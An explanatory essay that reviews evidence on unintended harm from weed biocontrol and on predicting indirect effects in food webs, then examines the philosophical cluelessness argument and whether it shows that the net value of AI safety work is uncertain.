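In biological control, people release a natural enemy of a pest, called an agent. Agents used against weeds are mostly insects, with a few fungi and mites. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, looked for harm to other plants from 512 agents released around the world up to 2012. They graded each recorded attack as minimal (occasional feeding on the wrong plant), minor, moderate, major or massive. Attacks graded moderate or worse affect the plant's whole population, not just individual plants. Forty-three agents (about 8%) had recorded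 attacks, but only four (0.8%) had attacks graded moderate or worse. All the plants those four harmed were cacti or thistles from the same genus as the target weed.

The only "massive" case was the cactus moth. People released it in the Caribbean in 1957 to control native prickly pears they regarded as weeds. It later reached Florida, either on its own or in shipments of nursery plants, and now threatens a critically endangered cactus there. The people who approved the release were judging its effects on Caribbean islands, but the worst harm happened in another country.

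A later review, *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019), found more attacks. Of 457 agents released up to 2008, 60 (13%) had attacked a native or useful plant in the field. The review also used theses, unpublished reports and personal communications, which probably explains some of the difference. The two reviews roughly agree on serious harm. Hinz and colleagues thought only two deliberately released agents could reduce the population of a plant other than their target, and both were thistle weevils of the kind Louda's team studied. They discuss the cactus moth separately.

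These rates are probably too low, for two reasons. The first is that few people look for harm. New Zealand has released 50 agents, and eight are known to attack other plants, a rate of 16%. But researchers there have systematically surveyed only 33 of the 50, and among those the rate is 24%. New Zealand probably does more of these surveys than any other country. If records elsewhere miss harm at the same rate, the worldwide figure of 13% would be nearer 20%. Hinz and colleagues reply that in the countries most active in weed control, someone would have noticed any major damage to a rare plant. That is plausible for a conspicuous cactus but less so for a prairie thistle, given that ecologists discovered the weevil's attack on the Platte thistle by accident.

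The other reason is that many agents die out after release, before they can do harm. Messing and Wright report that, across all biological control, only about one attempt in three establishes the new species, and only 16% fully control the pest. Hinz and colleagues found attacks on other plants after 8% of all 1,517 releases, but after about 13% of the 652 releases with a record of how common the agent became. The higher rate is the better estimate for an agent that is expected to thrive.

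Both reviews also leave out most indirect harm. Hinz and colleagues excluded it because so few examples had been documented. Suckling and Sforza tried to grade it but found most of the evidence weak. The most common side effect they saw was another weed replacing the original one. A count of attacks on other plants would have missed, for example, the gall flies' effect on deer mice.

There is less evidence about agents released against insect pests. van Driesche and Hoddle (2016), in *Non-target effects of insect biocontrol agents and trends in host specificity*, list five kinds of side effect, including attacks on native insects, interbreeding with them, and effects through the food web, some of which help other species. Hajek, Hurley and colleagues (2016), in *Exotic biological control agents*, point out that people seldom monitor these agents after release, and consider indirect effects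 inherently unpredictable.

### Testing what an insect will eat

Before releasing an insect against a weed, researchers now test which other plants it will accept. They begin with the weed's closest relatives and move on to more distant ones, because related plants share the traits an insect uses to recognise its food. In a no-choice test, they shut the insect in with a single plant species and see whether it feeds, lays eggs or develops. In a choice test, they include the weed as well. They also search the insect's native range to see what it eats there.

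This routine took a century to develop. Until 1960, researchers either did no tests or checked only that the insect would leave crops alone. From 1961 to 1990 they tested more relatives of the weed, but usually chose plants from the weed's original home rather than from the country where they meant to release the insect. They did not regularly include plants native to the release country until about 1990.

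Harm fell over the same period. Among agents first released before 1961, 18.2% attacked other plants, compared with 9.9% of those released between 1991 and 2008. That difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the rate per release fell from 14.8% to 5.3%, which is clearly significant. The share of agents that caused sustained attack, meaning they could live on the other plant even without the weed, fell from 12% to 1%.

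Some of this decline may not be real, because people have had less time to notice harm from recent agents. Those released between 1991 and 2008 had been in the field for 11 to 28 years when Hinz and colleagues published, which may be too short to notice some harms, as the thistle weevil showed. Stricter rules may also have kept out riskier insects. But better testing probably contributed. Attacks on plants that nobody had tested fell from 54% of cases in the middle period to 16% in the latest one, as one would expect if researchers were choosing better plants to test.

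Hinz and colleagues divided the attacks into 132 cases, which can be sorted much like the six disasters. In 70 of them, evidence available before the release had pointed to an attack, although in 21 of those the damage was greater than anyone expected. In four (3%), researchers had tested the plant and wrongly declared it safe. In the other 58, nobody had tested the plant, and some of these cases involved plants that no sensible test list would have included. An agent that has stripped its weed bare will sometimes chew on unrelated plants nearby for a few days, but it can't breed on them and does no lasting harm.

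The four mistakes show how tests can mislead. A seed beetle released against Scotch broom also attacked tree lucerne. Researchers had tested it only by offering it a choice of plants, but an insect that becomes active when the weed has no suitable seed pods doesn't have that choice in the field. A gall wasp had also had only choice tests. A moth came from a different population than the one researchers had tested. A leaf beetle ate sunflowers because pollen from the weed had landed on them. None of the four insects did significant damage.

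Thorough field surveys can reveal risks that cage tests miss. In 1995 Australia released a sap-sucking bug to control lantana, and it then attacked fiddlewood, a popular garden tree that nobody had tested. Later surveys in Mexico, where the bug comes from, found it living on fiddlewood in small numbers. If researchers had known this earlier, they would almost certainly have tested the tree.

Tests can also make an insect look more dangerous than it is. Caged insects often eat plants that they ignore outdoors, so regulators may turn down safe agents, as Landcare Research's *New insights into predicting non-target impacts* warns. South Africa avoided this mistake with three beetles it wanted to use against invasive nightshades. All three developed on aubergines in the laboratory, but regulators approved them, partly because none had ever been a pest of aubergines in its native range. One of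 the beetles is now suppressing its weed across a wide area, and its only known damage to aubergines was in one private vegetable patch. American regulators might have rejected the beetles. *Successes We May Not Have Had*, by Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues, reviewed five agents that had worked well in the United States and concluded that probably none of them would be approved today. The harm from these refusals goes unnoticed, because weeds that an agent might have controlled just keep spreading.

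### How an indirect effect can reverse a direct one

Host-range tests work well because they ask a narrow question about two species. It is much harder to predict what happens when an effect passes through a third. Suppose an island has seabirds, rats and cats. The cats eat both birds and rats, and the rats eat the birds' eggs. Managers want to remove cats to help the birds. (The figures that follow are invented, and a "unit" is a unit of abundance, not one animal.)

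Removing one unit of cats directly saves 0.3 units of birds. It also allows rats to increase by 0.8 units, and each extra unit of rats costs the island 0.5 units of birds. The net change in birds is therefore

0.3 − (0.8 × 0.5) = −0.1.

The managers killed cats to save birds and ended up with fewer birds, which is a backfire in the strict sense. If the cats had been holding back fewer rats, so that the rats increased by only 0.5 units, the birds would have gained 0.05 (0.3 − 0.25).

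The managers would need fairly exact figures to get the sign right. Suppose they know the direct effect exactly, but know only that rats will increase by 0.6 to 1.0 units and that each additional unit of rats reduces birds by 0.4 to 0.6 units. The loss through rats is then between 0.24 and 0.6 units. Since the direct gain is 0.3, the net effect could be positive or negative.

A fourth species can change the answer again. Suppose the island also has owls that eat only rats. Each extra unit of rats supports one more unit of owls, and each unit of owls removes 0.5 units of rats. Rats now increase by only about 0.53 units, the solution of *x* = 0.8 − 0.5*x*. The birds lose about 0.27 through rats and gain 0.3 directly, for a net gain of about 0.03. A prediction that left out the owls would have had the wrong sign, even though owls have no direct effect on the seabirds.

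For larger food webs, ecologists do the same calculation with a matrix, **A**. Each entry is the effect of a small increase in one species on the growth of another. The negative inverse, −**A**⁻¹, contains the net effects. Each net effect is one species' total response, through every path in the web, when something keeps pushing another species up or down. The strength of a path depends on the product of its links. The number of paths multiplies as a web grows, so a small error in one link can affect many predictions.

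### Does a bigger food web make prediction hopeless?

Ecologists have studied this problem in simulations since the 1980s. They build a food web, calculate the true net effects, add errors to the links and check how many of the predicted signs are still right. In large webs, often only about half are, which is no better than tossing a coin. *Predicting community responses to perturbations* (Novak, Wootton and colleagues, 2011) found that predicting the signs requires very accurate measurements even in a web with about 25 links between pairs of species. Still, poor estimates of the links' strengths gave better predictions on average than knowing only which species help or harm which. *Exact probabilities for the indeterminacy of complex networks* (2016) replaced much of this simulation with formulas for the chance of predicting the wrong sign, given how large the errors in the links are likely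 to be.

Predictability depends heavily on how strong the links are in real food webs. Earlier studies had mostly drawn these strengths at random. Iles and Novak (2016), in *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs*, instead calculated them from body size, which largely determines how fast an animal uses energy and so how much it eats. They simulated webs of up to 60 species and tested predictions based on link strengths that were wrong by up to a factor of ten. Larger webs were still harder to predict than small ones, but among webs of the same size, those with more feeding links were easier to predict.

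This happens because the densely connected webs contain a few very strong links and many weak ones. An indirect effect that passes through several links usually fades at a weak one. In the island example, the rats matter only because both links, from cats to rats and from rats to birds, are strong. In a web dominated by a few strong links, ecologists can therefore get most of the signs right by measuring those few well. When Iles and Novak removed the errors from the strongest 5% of links, predictions in the densely connected webs improved considerably.

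There is some evidence that indirect effects in ecosystems can be predicted. Sea otters benefit kelp by eating the urchins that graze on it, and they do so along a great length of coast, although the other species and the conditions vary. In experiments on 18 rocky shores, indirect effects accounted for 22% to 68% of the change in the community, and they were no more important in larger food webs. *Simple prediction of interaction strengths in complex food webs* reports that, in 600 simulated webs of 10 to 30 species, simple rules predicted well how removing one species would affect another. The rules used the abundance of both species and the body size of the one removed, and they worked better in larger webs.

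However, the optimistic result may not apply to most real ecosystems. Large food webs seem to be sparsely connected, and Iles and Novak's predictions for large, sparse webs were only slightly better than a coin toss. They suggest that such webs may look sparse only because ecologists overlook weak links. If so, real ecosystems are more predictable than they look, but ecologists would have to find the weak links to confirm this.

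### Trying the models on real organisms

Managers often want to predict how removing one species will affect others. Before removing cats from Hermite Island in Australia, they wanted to know what would happen to the rats, two native marsupials and a native bird. On California's Channel Islands, they needed to know how removing pigs would affect foxes and golden eagles. *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* (Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested whether standard models could answer such questions for ecosystems far simpler than an island's.

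One study used records from 110 laboratory cultures, each containing three to five species of single-celled animals that researchers had counted daily for 19 days. For each culture, the study found 500 versions of a standard population model that fitted the counts about equally well. It then simulated holding down one species' numbers and checked whether at least 85% of the versions predicted the same direction of change for each of the others. For 91% of the simulated interventions, the prediction was ambiguous. The versions often differed even on whether two species competed, helped each other, or were predator and prey.

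The models also did badly when Botelho and colleagues tested them against known results. The researchers fitted the models to the first 18 days of data and used them to predict the numbers of each species on day 19. None of the 50 best versions for each culture came within 25% of the actual numbers for every species. The models generally did worse than assuming that the numbers would stay the same as on day 18.

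The title of their paper overstates this result. Nobody suppressed a species in the cultures, so the 91% measures how often the models disagreed, not how often they were wrong. Botelho and colleagues also fitted the models only to data from undisturbed cultures, which are a poor guide to what happens after a disturbance. A manager who had already removed some cats would know more. But prediction is harder in the field, where most ecologists have worse counts and ecosystems have more species, changing weather, and organisms moving in and out. The results are a good reason to distrust an untested model fitted to a few years of wildlife counts.

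A model can do better when it includes what people already know about who eats whom. In *How to predict community responses to perturbations* (2013), Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues applied such a model to Gatun Lake in Panama, where people had introduced the peacock bass, a predatory fish. They used the lake's known food web and estimated the strength of its links from general rules about body size. The model gave the right direction of change for 9 of the 12 groups of species. Coin tosses would get at least nine right about 7% of the time, and the outcome was already known, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive. The model got most of the straightforward effects right, such as the decline of several fish that the bass ate. It was wrong about the black tern, the blackbelt cichlid and a group of small fish. It had predicted that the tern and the small fish would gain from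 the decline of their competitors, but they declined too.

Aufderheide and colleagues also found that, in their simulated food webs, such predictions would improve most from measuring the death and feeding rates of long-lived top predators that eat many kinds of prey. Ecologists with little money could measure these rates first, update the model, and use it to choose what to measure next.

They could also learn from a small intervention. Liang (2026), in *Mutual Linearity in Nonlinear Population Dynamics*, proved that in the same standard model that Botelho and colleagues used, if managers change anything about one species, such as its death rate or its appetite, the abundances of all the species settle along a single straight line. Because two points determine a line, managers could measure the island's populations once before a small cull of cats and once after everything had settled. From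 then on, they could use a change in the number of cats to calculate how much the birds and rats should change, without knowing the strength of any link.

This is a mathematical argument for the adaptive management that Delon and Purves recommend, though so far only in theory and simulation. The simple rule fails, however, when an intervention directly changes several species at once, as warming does. If the other species respond to one another in more complicated ways than the model allows, the line becomes a curve. Populations may also take years to settle, so a measurement taken too soon could miss a slow indirect effect. The line also bends whenever a species dies out or a new one moves in. A small cull can therefore be a good guide to the effects of a larger one only up to the first extinction, and managers may not know how close that is.

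## What is cluelessness, and does it cover AI safety work?

Some philosophers conclude that we are clueless about almost everything we do, meaning that we have no adequate reason to judge one action's total consequences better than, worse than or equal to another's. They reason that an action goes on having effects, through other people, for as long as there are people. Ecologists predicting the effects of a cull can at least list the species on the island and stop counting after a few years, but someone asking whether an action makes the world better on the whole has no such stopping point. If the philosophers' argument works, it applies to an AI testing law as much as to a gene drive.

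### Why small actions have huge effects

The philosopher James Lenman made the argument in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, he started from actions that change who will exist. Killing someone or having a child obviously does this, but so do many trivial actions, because they are among the causes of somebody's conception. A change in who exists has enormous consequences that nobody can trace, so the consequences we can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total.

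Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of someone who stops on the way home to help an old woman across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both their journeys, which delays or hurries other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. If it does, a different child is born, and everything that child and its descendants do is partly a result of helping the old woman. Andreas Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells the story of Johann Kühberger, a German priest who told a colleague that as a boy he had saved Adolf Hitler, then also a boy, from drowning in the Danube.

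Greaves disagrees with the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's suggestion that such effects fade with time, like ripples on a pond. She finds it implausible because an action that changes who is born in one generation changes the identity of even more people in the next. The good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out. Suppose each distant effect adds or subtracts one unit of value, with equal chances. The total's typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects, so it is on average about 8 units after 100 effects and about 80 units after 10,000. The good of helping one person across the road will almost certainly be smaller than that. So when we judge that an action will turn out for the best, we can't be much more than 50% confident.

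### When the unknown effects cancel

Greaves accepts all this about how actions turn out, but denies that it matters for deciding what to do, because a decision has to rely on expected value. For every story in which helping the old woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. If the chance of the dictator is one in a billion either way, it doesn't affect which action has the higher expected value, and only the woman's wish to cross the road is left to consider. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

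Her answer relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns two possibilities equal probability when we have no more reason to believe one than the other. Lenman rejected that principle, as many philosophers do, because it can give contradictory probabilities. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf and you know nothing about the colours of the covers. The probability of red is 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but 1/5 if you divide them into five colours. Greaves replies that this rules out only a completely general version of the principle. Medical researchers often assign equal probabilities before they look at the results of a trial, and few people reject their doctor's advice for that reason. She admits that nobody has yet worked out exactly when such reasoning is allowed.

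*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her answer, arguing that simple cases can't be separated from complex ones in the way she needs. Joanna Burch-Brown (2014) also thought Lenman too pessimistic, but for a different reason. In *Clues for consequentialists* she argued on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, even if nobody can trace the consequences of a single act.

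### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves calls the harder cases complex cluelessness. In these cases, we have specific reasons to think that one action's less foreseeable consequences would tend to be much better than another's, specific reasons to think they would tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bed nets. Charity evaluators usually rank it by how many deaths of young children it prevents. But saving children also affects population size. The children grow up and have children, while parents who expect their children to survive may choose to have fewer. Even if we knew the overall change, we would still have to decide whether a larger population is good or bad. Nets paid for by foreigners might also make citizens less likely to demand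 decent health care from their governments, a worry Greaves takes from the political scientist Emily Clough.

The principle of indifference doesn't help here. The arguments that the world is overpopulated and the arguments that it is underpopulated rest on different evidence, so they aren't symmetric. An unresolved debate also doesn't mean that each side has a 50% chance of being right.

In this respect, AI safety work is much more like the bed nets than like the old woman. There are specific reasons to suspect that a testing law would push some work to less careful developers, and to think that it would stop some dangerous releases. There is no equally plausible story in which companies move abroad because a country did *not* pass a testing law. An analyst therefore can't dismiss these effects by saying that anything might cause anything.

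Greaves presented this second half of her paper as tentative. She ended it by pointing out that people face conflicting reasons of this kind when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, and governments do when they consider going to war. Most of us make such decisions somewhat arbitrarily and don't feel paralysed. She thought that either people worry too much about cluelessness when they give to charity, or her three conditions fail to identify what is really troubling about it.

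### Using a set of probabilities

If the evidence doesn't support any exact probability, one option is not to assign one. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) asks whether we must always judge one outcome more likely than another, less likely, or exactly as likely, or whether "none of the above" can be the right answer. Philosophers represent this last state of mind with an imprecise credence, a set of probabilities in place of a single number. The set means that the person's evidence doesn't favour any one of these probabilities, not that one of them is the true number and more thought would reveal it.

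Consider the invented testing law from the start, which would either prevent 10 units of harm or cause 12. If *p* is the probability that it prevents harm, its expected value is

10*p* − 12(1 − *p*) = 22*p* − 12.

This is positive when *p* is above about 0.545. Suppose the evidence only narrows *p* down to between 0.5 and 0.6. The expected value is then anywhere from −1 to +1.2, so passing the law is better than doing nothing under some of the probabilities in the set and worse under others.

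Under the maximality rule, one action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability distribution in the set. By that rule, neither the law nor doing nothing is better than the other. They aren't equally good either, since that would require their expected values to match under every distribution. The two options are therefore incomparable, and the rule permits both.

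Incomparable options differ from equally good ones in what happens when one of them improves a little. If the law and doing nothing were exactly equal, any small extra benefit would make the law the better choice. But if *p* is still between 0.5 and 0.6, and somebody adds a clause to the law that is certain to do 0.5 units of good, the law's expected value rises to between −0.5 and +1.7, and the options remain incomparable. The clause would have to do more than 1 unit of good to make the law the better choice. Cluelessness is hard to resolve because one more argument in favour of an intervention doesn't help unless it is strong enough to make the whole range positive.

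Imprecision doesn't always have this result. If the evidence put *p* between 0.6 and 0.7, the law would be worth between +1.2 and +3.4, so we could recommend it without knowing the exact figure. Whether cluelessness threatens AI safety work therefore depends on how wide a range of probabilities the evidence supports.

### Malaria nets and Batkid

Mogensen used this framework to ask how much of the usual advice about charity still holds. In 2013 the Make-A-Wish Foundation arranged for Miles Scott, a boy who had finished treatment for leukaemia, to spend a day in San Francisco as Batman's assistant, "Batkid". The event cost the city about $105,000, which two donors covered. An average wish costs about $7,500. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for roughly $4,500. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that donors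 should prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, because saving a life is better than granting a wish.

Mogensen thinks this is true only if everything else is equal, and nobody knows whether it is. Some studies find that when fewer children die, births fall enough to offset the deaths avoided, while others find a smaller fall. If the population grows, that may strain the environment, but larger populations have historically produced more inventions. Those inventions might make human extinction more or less likely.

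Even a minute effect on extinction would matter more than everything else in the calculation. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. That estimate assumes a future containing at least 10¹⁶ people, since a millionth of a percentage point is a chance of 10⁻⁸ and

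10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸.

By the same arithmetic, a programme of giving out nets would do as much harm if it *raised* the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. If even one probability distribution in a donor's set includes a bad enough effect of this kind, the maximality rule does not require the donor to prefer the nets.

Mogensen admits he can't prove the set has to be so wide. Philosophers have no accepted method for deriving a set of probabilities from evidence, and he relies on the intuition that our evidence is too poor to exclude such a distribution. He also says only that nobody has ruled out maximality. Other rules for choosing with imprecise credences are sometimes stricter.

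Mogensen gives AI only a few lines. Donors who care most about the distant future might prefer to reduce the risk of extinction directly, for example by spreading awareness of the dangers of AI. But there is no good evidence that such efforts achieve their ultimate aim, and he expects none, because the results would take far too long for anyone to observe. He therefore doubts that donors are obliged to prefer this work, though maximality would still allow them to choose it. He suspects that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but he can't find a convincing decision theory that supports them and also adequately accounts for the uncertainty.

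### The argument from unawareness

The outcomes discussed so far are all ones that somebody could describe. The problem is hardest when there is unawareness, which is DiGiovanni's subject. Some possible outcomes have never occurred to anyone, and people conceive of others only vaguely. "Rogue AI takes over" covers an immense number of possible histories, some dreadful and some perhaps tolerable. A gambler who is uncertain about a die roll can still list the six faces and the payoff for each, but a person who is unaware can't complete the list of outcomes, or can't say what they are worth.

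DiGiovanni developed the argument in a series of essays in 2025 and restated it in June 2026. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026), which shares its title with Greaves's paper, divides the argument into three premises. The normative premise sets a condition for preferring action A to action B on impartial grounds, that is, because of the consequences for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. We have to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, able to add up every possible consequence of both actions, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough for A to seem good as a rule of thumb.

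According to the conceptual premise, we may understand the consequences too coarsely to have any such expectation. In that case A and B are incomparable, and we shouldn't force a comparison by making up an exact figure or going with a best guess. DiGiovanni counts our understanding as too coarse if the verdict changes with arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing detail.

The empirical premise is that our understanding of any two actions really is that coarse. If all three premises hold, nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. When asked, he agreed that this covers even a choice between torturing one's family and friends and giving $100 to a charity for shrimp, as far as expected impartial welfare is concerned. He added that other values still forbid the torture. In his view, people can still be honest and compassionate without knowing how their actions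 will affect the universe, but they can't justify a career in AI safety, or in anything else, by its total consequences.

DiGiovanni thinks people who reject the conclusion should work out which premise they reject, because their priorities may depend on it. Someone who denies the normative premise, and thinks it legitimate to bracket the effects we are clueless about, should arguably work on problems whose effects come soon. Someone who prefers best guesses should try to include every strange consideration in them, however speculative. He is least sure of the normative premise and of the case against best guesses.

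### When to trust intuition

DiGiovanni argues that this reasoning does not rule out everyday acts such as eating a sandwich, even though a sandwich might kill the person who eats it through some mechanism nobody has thought of. On this view, intuition is trustworthy when people understand the mechanisms that produce the result and have a record of consistent success in similar cases. Both conditions hold for sandwiches, because people know roughly what food does to a body and have eaten countless sandwiches. Surprises in everyday life also tend to be small.

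The ecological record fits this test fairly well. When researchers predict which plants an insect will attack, they have the mechanisms and the record, and they are usually right. When they predict effects on a whole food web, they have much less of both, and their predictions are much worse.

Neither condition holds for the effects of AI safety work on the whole future. Nobody has watched an AI system far more capable than people develop, or seen what a civilisation does after such a system exists. DiGiovanni doesn't think it helps much to consider only the next ten years. If AI packs a century of technological change into that time, we can foresee the result no better than someone in 1900 could foresee the year 2000. He cares less about how far in the future an effect is than about how many unfamiliar paths lead to it.

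He thinks our record of trying to improve the distant future counts against us, because people have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of what was good. In an example from Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, a medieval Christian who cared about future generations might have backed the violent spread of Christianity and never thought of promoting science. Faster technological progress looked good for centuries, but may look bad to someone who thinks its main effect now is to leave less time to make AI safe. Early warnings about powerful AI seemed plainly useful until some of the people who gave them began to suspect that their warnings had encouraged others to build it. If considerations like these keep turning up, there are probably more that nobody has found.

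DiGiovanni's examples are reasonable evidence that confident views about the far future are fragile, but they don't show how fragile. He lists considerations that reversed people's conclusions but doesn't count those that left them unchanged, so we can't use his examples to estimate how often new discoveries will change whether an intervention looks good or bad.

DiGiovanni rejects the view that undiscovered considerations are a case of simple cluelessness, in which the good and bad ones cancel in expectation. Discovering a new reason to fear that an intervention will backfire should affect what we expect of the reasons still undiscovered, although it isn't clear how. The considerations we know of are also a biased sample, since people tend to notice what interests them or what their friends talk about. We don't know which way the bias runs on balance, which is different from knowing that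 it is zero. Delon and Purves blurred the same distinction when they wrote about nature.

### What a robust intervention would need

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, looks at how this affects the usual approach to preventing disasters, which is to choose a terrible outcome, study its causes, and do whatever seems likely to prevent it. He argues that such an intervention must meet two requirements. The first, outcome robustness, is that the targeted outcome matters in the way the intervention's backers suppose. The second, implementation robustness, is that the intervention moves that outcome in the direction they intend without doing greater harm elsewhere.

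China's sparrow campaign failed the first requirement because killing the sparrows reduced harvests. The cane toads failed the second because they did not control the beetles and poisoned native predators.

AI safety work usually targets the chance that a rogue AI takes control. It passes the first test only if a future in which people stay in control is better than one in which they don't, which may depend on who those people are. It passes the second only if the research makes a takeover less likely, after allowing for any help it gives to people building more powerful systems and any false confidence it gives to the companies that use it.

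### A worked example

DiGiovanni shows how either requirement can fail with a small model of AI safety research. He sorts the long-run future into four outcomes:

- a rogue AI fixes its own values in place permanently and colonises space;
- benevolent humans do so;
- malevolent humans do so;
- anything else happens, including futures in which nobody from Earth colonises space.

The research changes the probability of each outcome. Its net value is the sum, over all four, of the change in probability multiplied by the value of that outcome:

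net value = Σ Δ*p* × *V*.

The four changes in probability must add up to zero, because whatever probability one outcome loses, the others must gain. The inputs are DiGiovanni's guesses, which he calls wild. The units of value are arbitrary, so only the relative sizes of the values matter.

| Outcome | Change in probability | Value | Contribution | Value, second version | Contribution, second version |
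|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 | 0.2 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 0 | | **+0.0058** | | **−0.0122** |

In both versions, the research works as its backers intend and lowers the chance of a rogue-AI future by two percentage points. The only difference is the value of a future under benevolent humans. The research is good on balance if that value is 2.0 and bad if it is 0.2. DiGiovanni allows so low a figure because even kind humans might settle on their values too early or be unusually stubborn about philosophical questions.

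The first contribution in the table is negative because DiGiovanni gives the rogue-AI future a value of 0.7, so preventing it counts as a loss. Only half of the probability taken from that future goes to benevolent humans, and most of the rest goes to outcomes worth nothing. A future under benevolent humans therefore has to be worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as the rogue AI's, for the research to do more good than harm. Many people who work on AI safety would object to the 0.7. If a rogue AI's future is worth 0, which is also within his range, the totals become +0.0198 and +0.0018, and the research is good in both versions.

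This objection doesn't apply to another pair of DiGiovanni's cases, in which the rogue-AI future is worth 0, benevolent humans 0.6, malevolent humans −0.1, and anything else 0.5. When the research lowers the chance of a rogue AI by half a percentage point, its net value is +0.0005. When it raises the chance by the same amount, its net value is −0.0045. The extra probability of a rogue AI comes from the "anything else" category, which has positive value here. In a third pair, the research makes a rogue AI slightly less likely in both cases, but in one of them it mostly leads to other bad outcomes instead of a good human future. His example is a race between AI developers that ends in a war with new weapons of mass destruction. The net value again changes sign, from +0.0010 to −0.0003.

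The example shows that some inputs he finds defensible give a positive total and others a negative one. It doesn't show that AI safety research is more likely to do harm than good, and he doesn't claim that. Under the maximality rule, having totals of both signs is enough to make the research incomparable with doing nothing, because a single negative total in the set prevents it from being better. How much the example proves therefore depends on which inputs belong in the set. Someone who thinks it absurd to rate a rogue AI's future above that of benevolent humans can exclude that combination, which removes the first reversal.

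### How much of AI safety work does this cover?

At the widest scope, which counts every sentient being for all time, the argument applies to AI safety work about as well as to anything else. Someone who accepts all three premises can't exempt a favourite cause, and AI safety is an unlikely exception because its backers often justify it by its effects on the very distant future.

At the narrowest scope, the question is only whether the research makes an AI catastrophe less likely, so most of the table is irrelevant. Nobody has to decide what a galaxy run by benevolent humans is worth, or compare it with one run by machines. But even at this scope, DiGiovanni doesn't know the sign of the effect, because his range for the change in the chance of a rogue-AI future runs from a fall of two percentage points to a rise of one. *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness* similarly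 concludes that proposed measures for reducing extinction risk don't seem to meet the requirement of implementation robustness.

But his reasons for thinking the research might raise the risk are fairly ordinary. It could speed up the development of more capable AI, make companies complacent, or draw people away from more useful work. These are claims about what researchers and companies do, often within a few years, and people can look for evidence of them. That evidence could narrow his range from both ends and might leave it entirely on one side of zero.

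## What are the best replies to the cluelessness argument?

In August 2026, dozens of critics of DiGiovanni's argument took part in *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to help others most. Its competition received 76 essays. The philosopher Elliott Thornley won first prize, and the writer Magnus Vinding shared second prize with a pseudonymous author. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, a researcher who has written on the subject with DiGiovanni. They withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 and reported that the essays had not changed their minds much. This is only weak evidence against the essays, because all three judges had already published work that takes cluelessness seriously, and DiGiovanni was judging criticism of his own argument.

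### Perhaps the unknown effects cancel

DiGiovanni has collected and answered several well-known replies that predate the competition. MacAskill accepts that any action may do great harm by changing who is born. But he thinks the chance of doing even more good than expected cancels out the chance of harm, so we can focus on the effects we can estimate. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, reasons similarly about surprises. If he has no idea what they will look like, and no reason to think they will make an event more likely, he keeps the same estimate of its probability but expects that estimate to fluctuate more in future.

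For births, this is the answer Greaves gave, and it works as well as hers did. It fails for undiscovered considerations if, as DiGiovanni holds, each discovery should change what we expect of those still undiscovered. Robi Rahman, a reader, thought this was good news, because if we learn from a discovery which way our estimates are wrong, we can correct them and act. DiGiovanni answered that the information points in several directions and that it is unclear how to combine it. Suppose a researcher learns that early warnings about AI encouraged some people to build it. The researcher might conclude that safety work has more hidden harms than anyone thought, or that critics have by now searched so hard for hidden harms that the effects still undiscovered are mostly benefits.

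An exact balance between those two conclusions would be hard to defend, so DiGiovanni has the stronger argument here. Even if the reply had succeeded, it would not have helped AI safety work much, because an analyst who could ignore mechanisms that nobody has imagined would still have to weigh the known ones, such as faster AI development, and put a value on outcomes as vague as "benevolent humans colonise space".

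### Perhaps a best guess is good enough

Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, agrees that the unknown consequences are unlikely to cancel out neatly and that they probably matter more than the ones we can assess. But he would still give a numerical estimate of the total effect, which he treats as fragile, meaning he expects it to change a lot as he learns more.

Someone who uses a single probability can always reach a verdict. In the invented example of the testing law, the evidence put the probability of success between 0.5 and 0.6, and maximality did not settle whether to support the law. Someone whose best guess is 0.55 gets an expected value of 22 × 0.55 − 12, or +0.1, and should support it, while someone whose best guess is 0.54 gets −0.12 and should oppose it. DiGiovanni objects that the evidence doesn't favour either guess over the other.

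Greaves and MacAskill argued in 2025 that cluelessness is no worse than ordinary uncertainty, in which we also lack information but still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni replies that under ordinary uncertainty we can at least say exactly which outcomes we are trading off. Soares adds that we have to choose something, so we are placing a bet. That is true, but it doesn't show that we have a reason to bet on one side, just as having to pick one of two identical tins of soup doesn't give someone a reason to prefer either.

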